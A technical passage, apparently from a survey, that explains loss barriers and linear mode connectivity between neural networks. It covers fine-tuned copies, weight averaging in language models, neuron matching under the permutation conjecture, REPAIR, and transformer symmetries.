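Since networks become much less sensitive as they train, a fully pretrained model should make a good common starting point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned two copies on each of several image sets, including photographs, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found generally no barrier between the two copies, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either copy.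 Networks trained on the same images from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same weights.

The fine-tuned copies also shared more mistakes and had more similar internal activity than the networks trained from scratch. On the chest X-rays, two fine-tuned copies scored 0.82 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 in one of the early groups of layers, while two networks trained from scratch scored less than 0.01. In the last group the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so two copies in one basin can still differ a good deal in the layers closest to the output.

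One common explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an upper limit for the barrier at the midpoint between two networks. Like the estimate by Singh and colleagues, this limit grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance between the networks. On clip art, the distance between two networks was 178 after fine-tuning and 822 after training from scratch. If the curvature is the same for both pairs, the limit is about 21 times lower for the fine-tuned pair.

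But distance can't be the whole explanation. On the chest X-rays the two distances were 200 and 255, so the limits differ by a factor of only 1.6, yet the barrier appeared only between the networks trained from scratch. Song and Zheng also suggest that pretraining gives each neuron a role, which the fine-tuned copies keep, so averaging the copies combines neurons that do similar jobs. This fits the failure of shared random weights, since neurons in an untrained network have the same positions in both copies but no settled roles.

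### Averaging many fine-tuned copies

Averaging dozens of fine-tuned networks is a harder test of a shared basin than interpolating between two. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned 72 copies on ImageNet with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings. They then averaged the copies' weights and called the result a soup.

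| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

To make the greedy soup, they tried adding the copies one at a time, from best to worst, and kept each one only if it did not lower the averaged model's accuracy on held-out images. The final soup contained five of the 72 copies.

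The plain average is better evidence for a shared basin than the greedy soup, even though it scored slightly lower on ImageNet. It includes every copy, and it could hardly have scored within half a point of the best copy if high barriers had surrounded it. A greedy soup leaves out any copy that would lower its accuracy, so its success is little evidence about the copies it rejected. Wortsman and colleagues did find barriers between some pairs of fine-tuned copies, mainly when the learning rate was high.

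Averaging the weights of two models tended to help more when those weights had moved from the pretrained model in less similar directions. Some difference between the models is therefore useful, as long as no loss barrier separates them.

Gains on text were smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of BERT for each of four language tasks. The greedy soup was no better than the best single copy on two of the tasks, and it gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on the other two. Because the recipe can return the best copy alone, a gain of zero doesn't show whether the other copies were in the same basin.

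### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less stable

Juneja and colleagues concluded from fine-tuned copies of BERT that a pretrained language model may favour a small set of basins instead of one. A later section describes how those copies behaved. Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models.

They used MultiBERT, a public family of BERT models with checkpoints saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five language tasks, making one small change to one copy each time. The fully pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

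The same trend appeared in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, after fine-tuning on school-level mathematics problems. The three starting checkpoints had been trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of text, and the later ones led to higher barriers. Each of these fine-tuning results averages only two runs, so the experiments need repeating.

Longer pretraining lowered the barriers for a ResNet-50 pretrained on one set of small images and fine-tuned on another. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, changing the weights by up to 1% of the size of the initial weights left barriers of 0.01 or less. But among several vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models), the one given an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as an otherwise similar model without it, so the difference isn't simply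 one between images and text.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data too closely, which leaves it brittle when fine-tuning begins. They point out that the final MultiBERT checkpoint did worse than earlier ones on the two unstable tasks before any fine-tuning. On the question-answering task, it scored 44%, against 52% and 54% for the earlier checkpoints. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so they are weak support for the idea. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three, at 91%, so an unstable starting point can still lead to the best accuracy.

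The distance between two fine-tuned copies of BERT also had little or no relation to the loss barrier between them, so the small weight changes typical of fine-tuning don't guarantee that the straight line between two copies has no barrier.

### Averages inside released language models

Language model developers now routinely average weights. *WSM* (2025) distinguishes between averaging checkpoints from one run and averaging the results of several runs.

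Checkpoints from a single run share all their training up to the earliest of them. While the learning rate stays constant, the weights keep jittering around a low point, and averaging cancels some of the jitter. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares averaging with annealing, the usual practice of gradually lowering the learning rate. One model continued at a constant rate and another was annealed, each for 250 billion tokens. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints outperformed both models, and later they matched the annealed model. *Extra-Merge* (2026) already treats the plain average of recent checkpoints as the standard baseline. In the 25-trillion-token run behind *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers chose such an average as the base model for post-training.

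Averaging separate runs is closer to the spawning experiment. It usually happens in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model continues training on a smaller selection of data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) took a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders, and averaged the results. After finding this effective on six data mixes, the developers used it for their final models with 7 and 13 billion weights. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) averaged two mid-training runs that had used different samples of 100 billion tokens.

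In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured loss along the line between such runs. They trained several branches from one checkpoint of Ling-3.0-Tiny, a language model with 7.9 billion weights, varying the data order, learning rate, batch size or training method. They then averaged the best checkpoints within each branch. Some mixtures on the line between two of these averages had lower validation loss than either end.

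They explain the gain with a formula for how far the average of $N$ branches is expected to be above the lowest loss in the basin:

$$\text{excess loss} = B + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ comes from jitter inside each branch, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of checkpoints averaged per branch. $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between branches, which averaging within one branch cannot reduce. $B$ is the error that remains however many branches are averaged. The formula assumes that all the networks lie in one bowl-shaped region, so it explains why averaging helps when there is no barrier, but it doesn't explain why the barrier is absent.

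The improvements were consistent but small. An average of three full-length branches scored 68.96 on a set of benchmarks, against 68.55 for the best average from a single branch. Increasing the number of branches from two to five raised the best score from 68.79 to 69.08. Six checkpoints from each of two branches also did better than twelve from one, so the gain did not come only from having more checkpoints to choose from. After identical fine-tuning, the three-branch average still scored higher, 61.52 to 61.11.

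However, Huang and colleagues included only branches whose training loss stayed within 1% of the standard run's, so the branches were not a random sample. They warn that changing the settings too aggressively can produce an average worse than its members.

Sometimes averaging adds almost nothing. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) fine-tuned a search-ranking model four times from one checkpoint and averaged the weights. On two benchmarks, the average beat the typical single run by 0.001 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the variation between runs. An average that performs as well as the individual runs is still evidence against a large barrier at the averaged weights, but it doesn't measure the loss along the lines between pairs of runs.

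Readers who want to measure a barrier themselves can use OLMo 2 1B. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the model's developers released three mid-training runs with different seeds. The runs share the first 4 trillion tokens of training and were separate only for the 50 billion tokens of mid-training, about the last 1.2% of the total. The files are worth checking first, because *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the main published version of this model does not match the final checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from.

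### What shared history lets you assume

When two networks separated and how they trained afterwards help predict whether they share a basin. If they separated at the random initial weights, a barrier is likely in all but the smallest networks, even if they had the same seed. If they separated late in one run and continued with similar, moderate settings, there is likely to be little or no barrier. Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model probably share a basin too, but high learning rates make this less likely, and for language models it needs checking each time. Networks from separate pretraining runs have no shared training, and Yao and colleagues note that a straight path without a barrier between such networks typically requires matching them first.

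Shared history is never a substitute for measuring the line, or for comparing the two networks' answers on the inputs that matter.

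## Matching the neurons of independently trained networks

The loss barrier between two independently trained networks may exist only because their neurons are ordered differently, so researchers match the neurons and again measure the loss along the straight line between the networks. After matching, the barrier is much smaller for image classifiers and nearly gone in very wide networks, though some of the reduction in very wide networks has little to do with the reordering.

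### A swap that removes a barrier

Network A is the earlier toy network for $|x|$ with one change. Its input weights are still (1, −1), but its output weights are (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). If $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ stands for the function that each neuron applies, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

Network B is A with its neurons swapped. Its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1), so it also computes $x$. At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the straight line from A to B, every weight is A's weight multiplied by $1 - 2\lambda$, so the network computes $(1-2\lambda)^2 x$. The output is $x/4$ a quarter of the way along and 0 for every input at the midpoint. Swapping B's neurons back makes its weights identical to A's, which removes the barrier.

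Real networks are harder to match, because two runs never produce exact copies and the number of possible orders is enormous. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orders, and the numbers for separate layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at about $10^{3498}$ for a small network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and at $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50. Entezari and colleagues could try every order only for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 16 neurons, and a layer of 16 already has about 20 trillion orders.

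In ResNets and other convolutional networks, matching reorders channels instead of single neurons. Each channel scans the whole image for one pattern. ResNets also have residual connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, so all the layers that feed one such connection must have their channels in the same order.

### What the permutation conjecture claims

Entezari and colleagues proposed that differences in neuron order explain essentially all the barriers between separately trained networks. Informally, their conjecture is that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no two networks in the set have a barrier between them.

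The formal version says that for a given type of network there is some width $h$ such that, for every network at least that wide, there exist a set of solutions $S$ and a rule $Q$ that assigns a permutation (a reordering of the neurons) to each solution, with

$$B\big(Q(\theta_1)[\theta_1],\; \theta_2\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \in S$$

and an SGD solution belongs to $S$ with high probability. Here $Q(\theta_1)[\theta_1]$ is the first network after reordering.

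The two versions differ because the formal one permutes only the first network, and the same permutation has to work for every $\theta_2$ in the set. Reordering both networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them, so the condition is equivalent to $B(\theta_1, Q(\theta_1)^{-1}[\theta_2]) \approx 0$. If $S$ contains every reordered copy of its members, the second network in that expression can be any member of $S$. The formal conjecture would then imply that sufficiently wide networks need no matching, which is surely a stronger claim than its proposers intended.

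Many later papers quote a weaker claim, as Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They separate two properties that a set of networks might have:

- Weak connectivity means that for each pair of networks, some permutation of one of them removes the barrier. A different pair may need a different permutation.
- Strong connectivity means that each network has one permutation, fixed in advance, after which every pair in the set is connected.

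The properties are the same when there are only two networks. With three, matching B and C each to A may leave B and C badly matched to each other. Only strong connectivity would mean that all the networks fit into one basin, as the informal conjecture says.

Entezari and colleagues proved a result for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With high probability, some permutation makes the output of the mixed network differ from the weighted average of the two networks' outputs by an amount of order

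$$h^{-1/(2d+4)}$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden neurons and $d$ the number of inputs. Ignoring slowly varying factors, halving this bound takes a layer $2^{2d+4}$ times as wide, or about 17 million times for a network with just ten inputs. The theorem shows how width could help, but it says little about networks of practical size.

Their main experiment compared barriers between independently trained networks with barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Over more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier were about the same height and changed in the same way with width and depth. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also happen if there were several families of solutions, with barriers between families as well as between reordered copies within each family. Ruling that out requires finding the permutations.

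### Three ways to search for a permutation

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three search methods, which rely on activity, weights and loss respectively.

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. Both networks process the same $n$ examples, and for each layer the researchers record a table of activity, $Z^{(A)}$ or $Z^{(B)}$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. They then look for the permutation matrix $P$ that brings the two tables closest together:

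$$P = \arg\min_{P}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| Z^{(A)}_{:,i} - P Z^{(B)}_{:,i} \big\|^2$$

This is a linear assignment problem, like matching $d$ workers to $d$ jobs at the lowest total cost. Pairing the most similar neurons first can miss the highest total similarity. Suppose neuron A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and only 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, whereas the other pairing gives 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best assignment exactly and quickly, and they can solve each layer separately.

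Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

$$\arg\min_{\pi} \big\|\theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\big\|^2 = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \theta_A \cdot \pi(\theta_B)$$

The two forms are equivalent because reordering the weights doesn't change their overall size. In the two-neuron example, the product on the right is −4 with B's neurons in their original order and 4 after the swap.

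For a network with $L$ layers of weights $W_1, \dots, W_L$, leaving out biases, the product is a sum of one term per layer:

$$\langle W_1^{(A)}, P_1 W_1^{(B)} \rangle + \langle W_2^{(A)}, P_2 W_2^{(B)} P_1^\top \rangle + \dots + \langle W_L^{(A)}, W_L^{(B)} P_{L-1}^\top \rangle$$

Each bracket multiplies two tables of weights entry by entry and adds up the results. Every permutation appears in two terms, because moving a neuron moves both its incoming and its outgoing weights. The best order for one layer therefore depends on the orders of the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard with three or more layers of weights, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best.

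If all but one of the permutations stay fixed, however, what remains is another linear assignment problem. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Visit the layers in random order.
3. At each layer, solve the assignment problem for that layer's permutation and keep the result.
4. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best matching. It took 3 seconds for the network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. Kwok and colleagues used this algorithm on their slightly altered copies.

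The third method searches for the permutation that minimises the loss at the midpoint. Ordinary training can't do this because permutations change in jumps and have no gradient. The researchers therefore train a free set of weights $\tilde\theta_B$. At each step they replace these weights with the nearest permutation of B, compute the loss at the midpoint between that permutation and A, and apply the resulting gradient to $\tilde\theta_B$ as if the replacement had not happened. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, gave the lowest barriers of the three methods, but its advantage was fairly small and it needed far more computation.

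### Results for width and training time

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s and VGG-16s of ordinary width still had barriers after weight matching, but the barriers shrank as the networks became wider. With 32 times the usual number of channels, two ResNet-20s had no barrier between them, which nobody had shown before for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching two ordinary ResNet-50s reduced the barrier by 67%.

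Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that matching requires networks wide enough for the complexity of their data. They also list cases in which matching fails for other reasons, including VGG networks on handwritten digits, small networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings of its neurons.

Matching worked poorly on networks early in training and better as training went on. Other evidence suggests that the search is partly at fault, so this result doesn't show that networks become connectable only late in training. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work by Benzing and colleagues in which a permutation found at the end of training also connected the untrained networks. Sharma and colleagues found that a single permutation computed for two trained networks also lined up their partly trained versions at each earlier step, with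 low barriers between them. Permutations computed from the initial weights did not help after training, partly because weight matching depends heavily on large weights, which appear later in training.

### Two networks that no permutation can connect

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks by hand that no permutation connects. The task is to label a point, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, as positive if $x_1$ is below 0 and $x_2$ is above 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. Network A processes $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while network B does the reverse.

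Working through the weights shows that both networks compute the same output everywhere in the square:

$$f(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

Yet averaging their weights without reordering any neurons gives a network that outputs −1 for every point, labeling them all negative. The neurons in each hidden layer can be put in two orders, and none of the four combinations removes the barrier, because a permutation can only move neurons within a layer and these networks do the same computation in different layers.

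The conjecture concerns solutions that SGD is likely to find, so this example doesn't refute it. But any general connectivity must come partly from the training method, because the loss landscape also contains good solutions that no reordering can join. Ainsworth and colleagues say the same construction could be embedded in larger networks. The example also shows that, when comparing two trained networks, a barrier can remain after a perfect search for the best reordering even if the networks agree on every input in the training distribution.

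### Why averaged neurons go quiet

Even a good match pairs neurons that are only similar, and averaging similar neurons weakens their signals. Suppose the activities $X_1$ and $X_2$ of two paired neurons, before the ReLU, each have a variance of 1 across the data and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1 + 1 + 2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

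If $\rho = 1$, no variance is lost at the midpoint. In the two-neuron example before the swap, one neuron receives $x$ where its partner receives $-x$, so $\rho = -1$ and the variance is zero. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (*REPAIR*, 2022) found that well-matched neurons in real networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4. The variance at the midpoint is then 0.7, a loss of 30%.

The calculation is exact only for the first layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the signals. If every later layer lost the same share of variance, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the reduction does build up from layer to layer. In a matched and averaged network of 35 layers, the activity near the output barely changed with the input. The last layers of averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks lost more than 90% of their variance.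 Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse, and it explains why earlier researchers found that barriers between matched networks rose steeply with depth.

Their correction, REPAIR, restores the missing variance. For each neuron or channel, the mixed network should have

$$\text{mean}(X_\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\text{mean}(X_1) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(X_2)$$
$$\text{std}(X_\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\text{std}(X_1) + \lambda\,\text{std}(X_2)$$

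where std is the standard deviation. The correction works as follows:

1. Match the two networks and record each channel's mean and standard deviation in both.
2. Mix the weights at the chosen $\lambda$.
3. Run about 5,000 training images through the mixed network to measure its actual means and standard deviations.
4. Rescale and shift every channel to reach the targets, then fold these changes into the weights.

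For a first-layer neuron with $\rho = 0.4$, the fourth step multiplies the signal at the midpoint by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. No further training takes place. The table gives the accuracy of the midpoint network for several matched pairs.

| Network | Images | Matched | Matched and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
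| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18s scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the correction left a gap of only 1.4 points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap was still 20 points, but it fell to 13 when the networks were twice as wide.

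BatchNorm and LayerNorm both keep signals at a steady size. After training, BatchNorm applies a fixed rescaling learned from the training data, so it can't compensate when averaging two networks weakens the signal. LayerNorm can, because it recomputes the rescaling for each input. This difference explains two results that seemed to conflict. Singh and Jaggi had found a barrier of 16 percentage points between matched ResNets on CIFAR-10, using a more flexible matching method, while Ainsworth and colleagues found almost none in *Git Re-Basin*. Jordan and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the *Git Re-Basin* code, which used LayerNorm instead of the usual BatchNorm. The LayerNorm networks were slightly less accurate even before averaging.

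As Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, a corrected network no longer lies exactly on the straight line between the two originals, so their results support the conjecture only in a looser form. The results still suggest that much of the remaining barrier in deep networks comes from weakened signals, not from features the two networks don't share.

Matching and correction also work to some extent when the training data differ. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, into two halves and trained a network on each. One half had four-fifths of the images from the first fifty categories and a fifth of the images from the other fifty, and the second half had the reverse. A mixture of the matched networks had lower test loss on all 100 categories than either network alone, but not higher accuracy. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BatchNorm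 networks and REPAIR, and the best mixture's loss fell from 1.73 to 1.30. They attribute the improvement partly to the correction and partly to mixing better networks.

### Matching several networks at once

Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of networks, so it supports only weak connectivity. Entezari and colleagues searched for permutations that would connect five networks at once but found none that lowered the barriers much, although the same method did better on pairs. Ainsworth and colleagues extended weight matching to several networks and merged up to 32 of them without further training.

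Sharma and colleagues tested strong connectivity by matching two networks to an unrelated third, then measuring the barrier between the first two without matching those two directly to each other. The barrier was lower than without any matching, and the reduction was larger for wider networks. This should not have happened if each network could match the third only in its own way. Sharma and colleagues called the result the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible, and they conjecture that it holds for wide enough networks. There is little sign of it at ordinary widths.

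Their work on training runs also showed that a permutation that matched one network to a target matched the other networks in its basin to the same target. The same permutation aligned sparse versions of the two networks after repeated pruning. The researchers could also take the pattern of surviving connections from one network, reorder it, and use it to train the other to full accuracy.

### Very wide networks that need no matching

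Researchers had generally assumed that width helps because it offers more permutations to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* They averaged independently trained networks without matching their neurons and found that the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width, until it came close to that of the original networks. Randomly shuffling one network's neurons before averaging did not reduce accuracy.

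The table shows barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three merges. The fully connected and VGG-11 networks were 16 times their usual width, and the ResNet-20 networks were 32 times theirs.

| Network | Images | Accuracy barrier, unmatched (points) | Accuracy barrier, matched (points) | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
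| Fully connected | Clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Weight matching increased the average barrier in three of the four cases, so matching was not responsible for the low barriers. There were only three merges and the results varied widely, so this is not good evidence that matching does harm.

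The loss figures depend on calibration. Before calibration, the loss at the midpoint stayed well above that of the originals, even in the widest networks, so these networks are not connected by the ordinary definition of a loss barrier. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied each network's scores by a constant chosen to give the lowest loss on a fifth of the test images, and measured the barrier on the rest. Multiplying the scores doesn't affect accuracy.

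Their explanation is that a very wide averaged network behaves like its two parents running side by side. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the activity in one layer of the two parents, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ the weights into the next layer. If the averaged network's activity is proportional to $z_A + z_B$, the signal entering the next layer is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A\big)$$

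The first two terms are what each parent would compute on its own. The last two are interference, in which one parent's weights act on the other's activity. In very wide networks the interference nearly vanishes, because each network's weights respond to only a few of the many possible patterns of activity, and the patterns that one network's weights respond to have little effect on the other's. When Ito and colleagues reduced the training penalty on large weights, which makes the weights respond to more patterns, the effect disappeared.

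The factor of one half applies at every layer, so after ten layers the output is $1/1024$ of the parents' sum. This scaling preserves the top choice but makes the network far less confident, so calibration was necessary.

These results make a low barrier weaker evidence that very wide networks share features. Two such networks could use different features and still average well, because the averaged network has room for both sets without interference. The barrier-free ResNet-20s of Ainsworth and colleagues were also 32 times the usual width. Their result was stronger because it needed no calibration, but some of the benefit of width may have come from reduced interference rather than a better match. Smaller networks have less room for two separate sets of features, so a successful match between them is better evidence that they share features.

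### Giving neurons fixed roles

Matching would be unnecessary if each neuron took the same role in every run. One way to encourage this is to make the neurons differ by design. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied layers with the weights

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D \odot W$$

where $W$ is trained as usual, $F$ and $D$ are the same in every run, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A zero in $D$ stops training from changing that connection. With a suitable pattern of zeros, no two neurons are interchangeable, and the exact permutation symmetries are gone.

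This alone did not connect the networks. When the blocked connections were zero, fully connected networks from different seeds still had high barriers, and matching lowered them about as well as in ordinary networks. This is because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a neuron with no connection to one pixel can get much the same information from the next. Two neurons can therefore still exchange roles on the inputs the network receives, even though an exact exchange is impossible.

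Bürgin and colleagues measure how strongly a neuron is tied to its role by the smallest weights it needs to compute a given function on the data. Training favours small weights, so separate runs should assign two neurons the same roles if swapping them would require much larger weights, but may not if the increase would be small. Swaps require much larger weights when the fixed random weights in $F$ are large. With such fixed weights, fully connected networks had low barriers without any matching, and ResNets did to some degree.

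This works only if the data vary in enough directions. On artificial data that varied in only 2 directions, accuracy at the midpoint was 46.4 points below that of the endpoints, even with the fixed weights. The gap was 15.7 points with 8 directions and 6.1 with 32. Each figure is an average over just two pairs of networks. Strong fixed weights also limit what the network can learn with small trainable weights.

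The same reasoning applies to ordinary networks. Besides the exact symmetries, they have approximate ones that hold only on inputs similar to the training data. Two networks that differ by an approximate symmetry agree on the training data but may disagree on other inputs.

### What theorems establish

Proofs of connectivity mostly cover networks with few layers. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to prove that wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability. This result goes further than Entezari and colleagues' theorem because it covers trained networks.

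More width doesn't always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. As width increased, the barrier after matching fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Entezari and colleagues had seen a similar peak in unmatched networks with few layers, at about the width needed to fit the training data.

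Zhao and colleagues proved that permuting neurons is enough to connect the perfect solutions of deep networks without ReLUs, in which each layer only multiplies by a square, invertible matrix. For two layers, the perfect solutions form two separate pieces, one where the determinant of the first matrix is positive and one where it is negative. No continuous path of perfect solutions joins the pieces, because the determinant would have to pass through zero, where the matrix isn't invertible. Swapping two neurons swaps two rows of the matrix, which flips the sign of the determinant and moves the solution to the other piece. Networks with more layers have more pieces, which permutations can also connect. The connecting paths may be curved, so this doesn't prove linear mode connectivity.

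They also proved that barriers can be arbitrarily high because of the rescaling symmetry. For example, a network with a single hidden neuron that computes $w_2 w_1 x$ outputs $x$ with weights (1, 1) and also with weights (100, 0.01). Halfway between them, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, and the output is about $25.5x$. Reordering can't remove this barrier because there is only one neuron. In larger networks, the barrier can still be unbounded after the best reordering of the last hidden layer, although the proof leaves open whether reordering other layers as well would lower it.

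In practice such extreme pairs are rare, because SGD tends to keep the sizes of successive layers in balance. Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their conjecture for that reason. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the barrier between two solutions that differ only by rescaling is bounded if their weights are bounded. They further showed that if two solutions are joined by a curve of constant loss with small curvature, at most $\kappa$, every point on the straight line between them is within about $\kappa\,\|\theta_B - \theta_A\|^2/8$ of other solutions with that loss. The barrier must then be low, as long as the loss doesn't change too steeply.

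### How far the conjecture holds

The weak form of the conjecture is well supported for fully connected networks with a few wide layers and simple data. Several algorithms remove the barrier on handwritten digits, and there is a proof for two-layer networks. For convolutional networks, the evidence depends on width. On CIFAR-10, a straight line can join very wide ResNets with LayerNorm without a barrier, and REPAIR comes close to this for ordinary ResNets by using points slightly off the line. On ImageNet, a gap of 13 to 20 points remains even after correction. The only evidence for the strong form, in which all solutions fit into one basin, comes from third networks.

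The remaining barriers don't disprove the conjecture, because it requires only that some sufficient width exists, and a failure at any particular width is compatible with that. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width.

The same difficulty arises when comparing just two networks. The quantity of interest is the lowest barrier that any permutation can achieve, and a search yields a single permutation $\hat\pi$:

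$$\min_{\pi} B\big(\theta_A, \pi(\theta_B)\big) \;\le\; B\big(\theta_A, \hat\pi(\theta_B)\big)$$

The barrier after matching is therefore an upper bound on the lowest barrier that any permutation could give, apart from measurement error. Weight matching and activation matching minimise a distance between weights or activations, which may lower the barrier but doesn't directly minimise it. Allowing symmetries other than permutations, including some important ones in transformers, could lower the minimum further.

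Searches do miss good permutations. Entezari and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, on reordered copies of a single VGG or ResNet. Undoing the reordering would have matched the copies exactly, but the search failed even to lower the barrier. Weight matching passed a similar test in a handful of trials, recovering the exact permutation in three or four passes. Anyone who finds a barrier after matching can run the same check on their own network. If the algorithm can't recover a known permutation, its failure on two separately trained networks isn't evidence that no good permutation exists. Passing the check doesn't show that the algorithm would find one, because an exact copy is much easier to match than a network that has learned from different random weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't treat a failed search as evidence either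 way.

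## Matching independently trained transformers and language models

Reordering neurons alone leaves a large loss barrier between independently trained transformers, because transformers have other symmetries that can move equivalent networks apart. Researchers have lowered the barrier much further by using those symmetries and tuning the transformations they allow on data. For language models, however, part of the improvement probably comes from fitting the mixed networks to the text used for tuning.

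### Why reordering is not enough

A transformer represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell\big(\text{norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers call the running vector $x_\ell$ the residual stream. The update $F_\ell$ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and from a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. The norm rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer processes it.

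Feed-forward neurons in a transformer can change order, just as neurons in an image classifier can, but the residual stream can change in many more ways. In a ResNet, ReLUs act on each channel separately, so the channels can change order but not mix. In a transformer, the norm is the only nonlinear step that acts directly on the stream, and it rescales the whole vector according to its length. Two runs can therefore end up with coordinate systems that differ by any rotation, and reordering the coordinates can't undo most rotations.

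In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) matched two small language models. The lowest barrier they found was 1.58 nats with only reorderings and 0.41 nats when they also allowed rotations of the residual stream.

### Rotations, head orders and changes inside heads

Let $G$ be a $d \times d$ rotation or reflection, so that $GG^\top = I$. It doesn't change the length of a vector, so for RMSNorm, a common type of norm that only rescales,

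$$\text{RMSNorm}(xG) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,G$$

To rotate the whole stream without changing the network's outputs, we adjust every set of weights that reads from the stream ($W_{\text{in}}$) or writes to it ($W_{\text{out}}$):

$$W_{\text{in}} \to G^\top W_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}\,G$$

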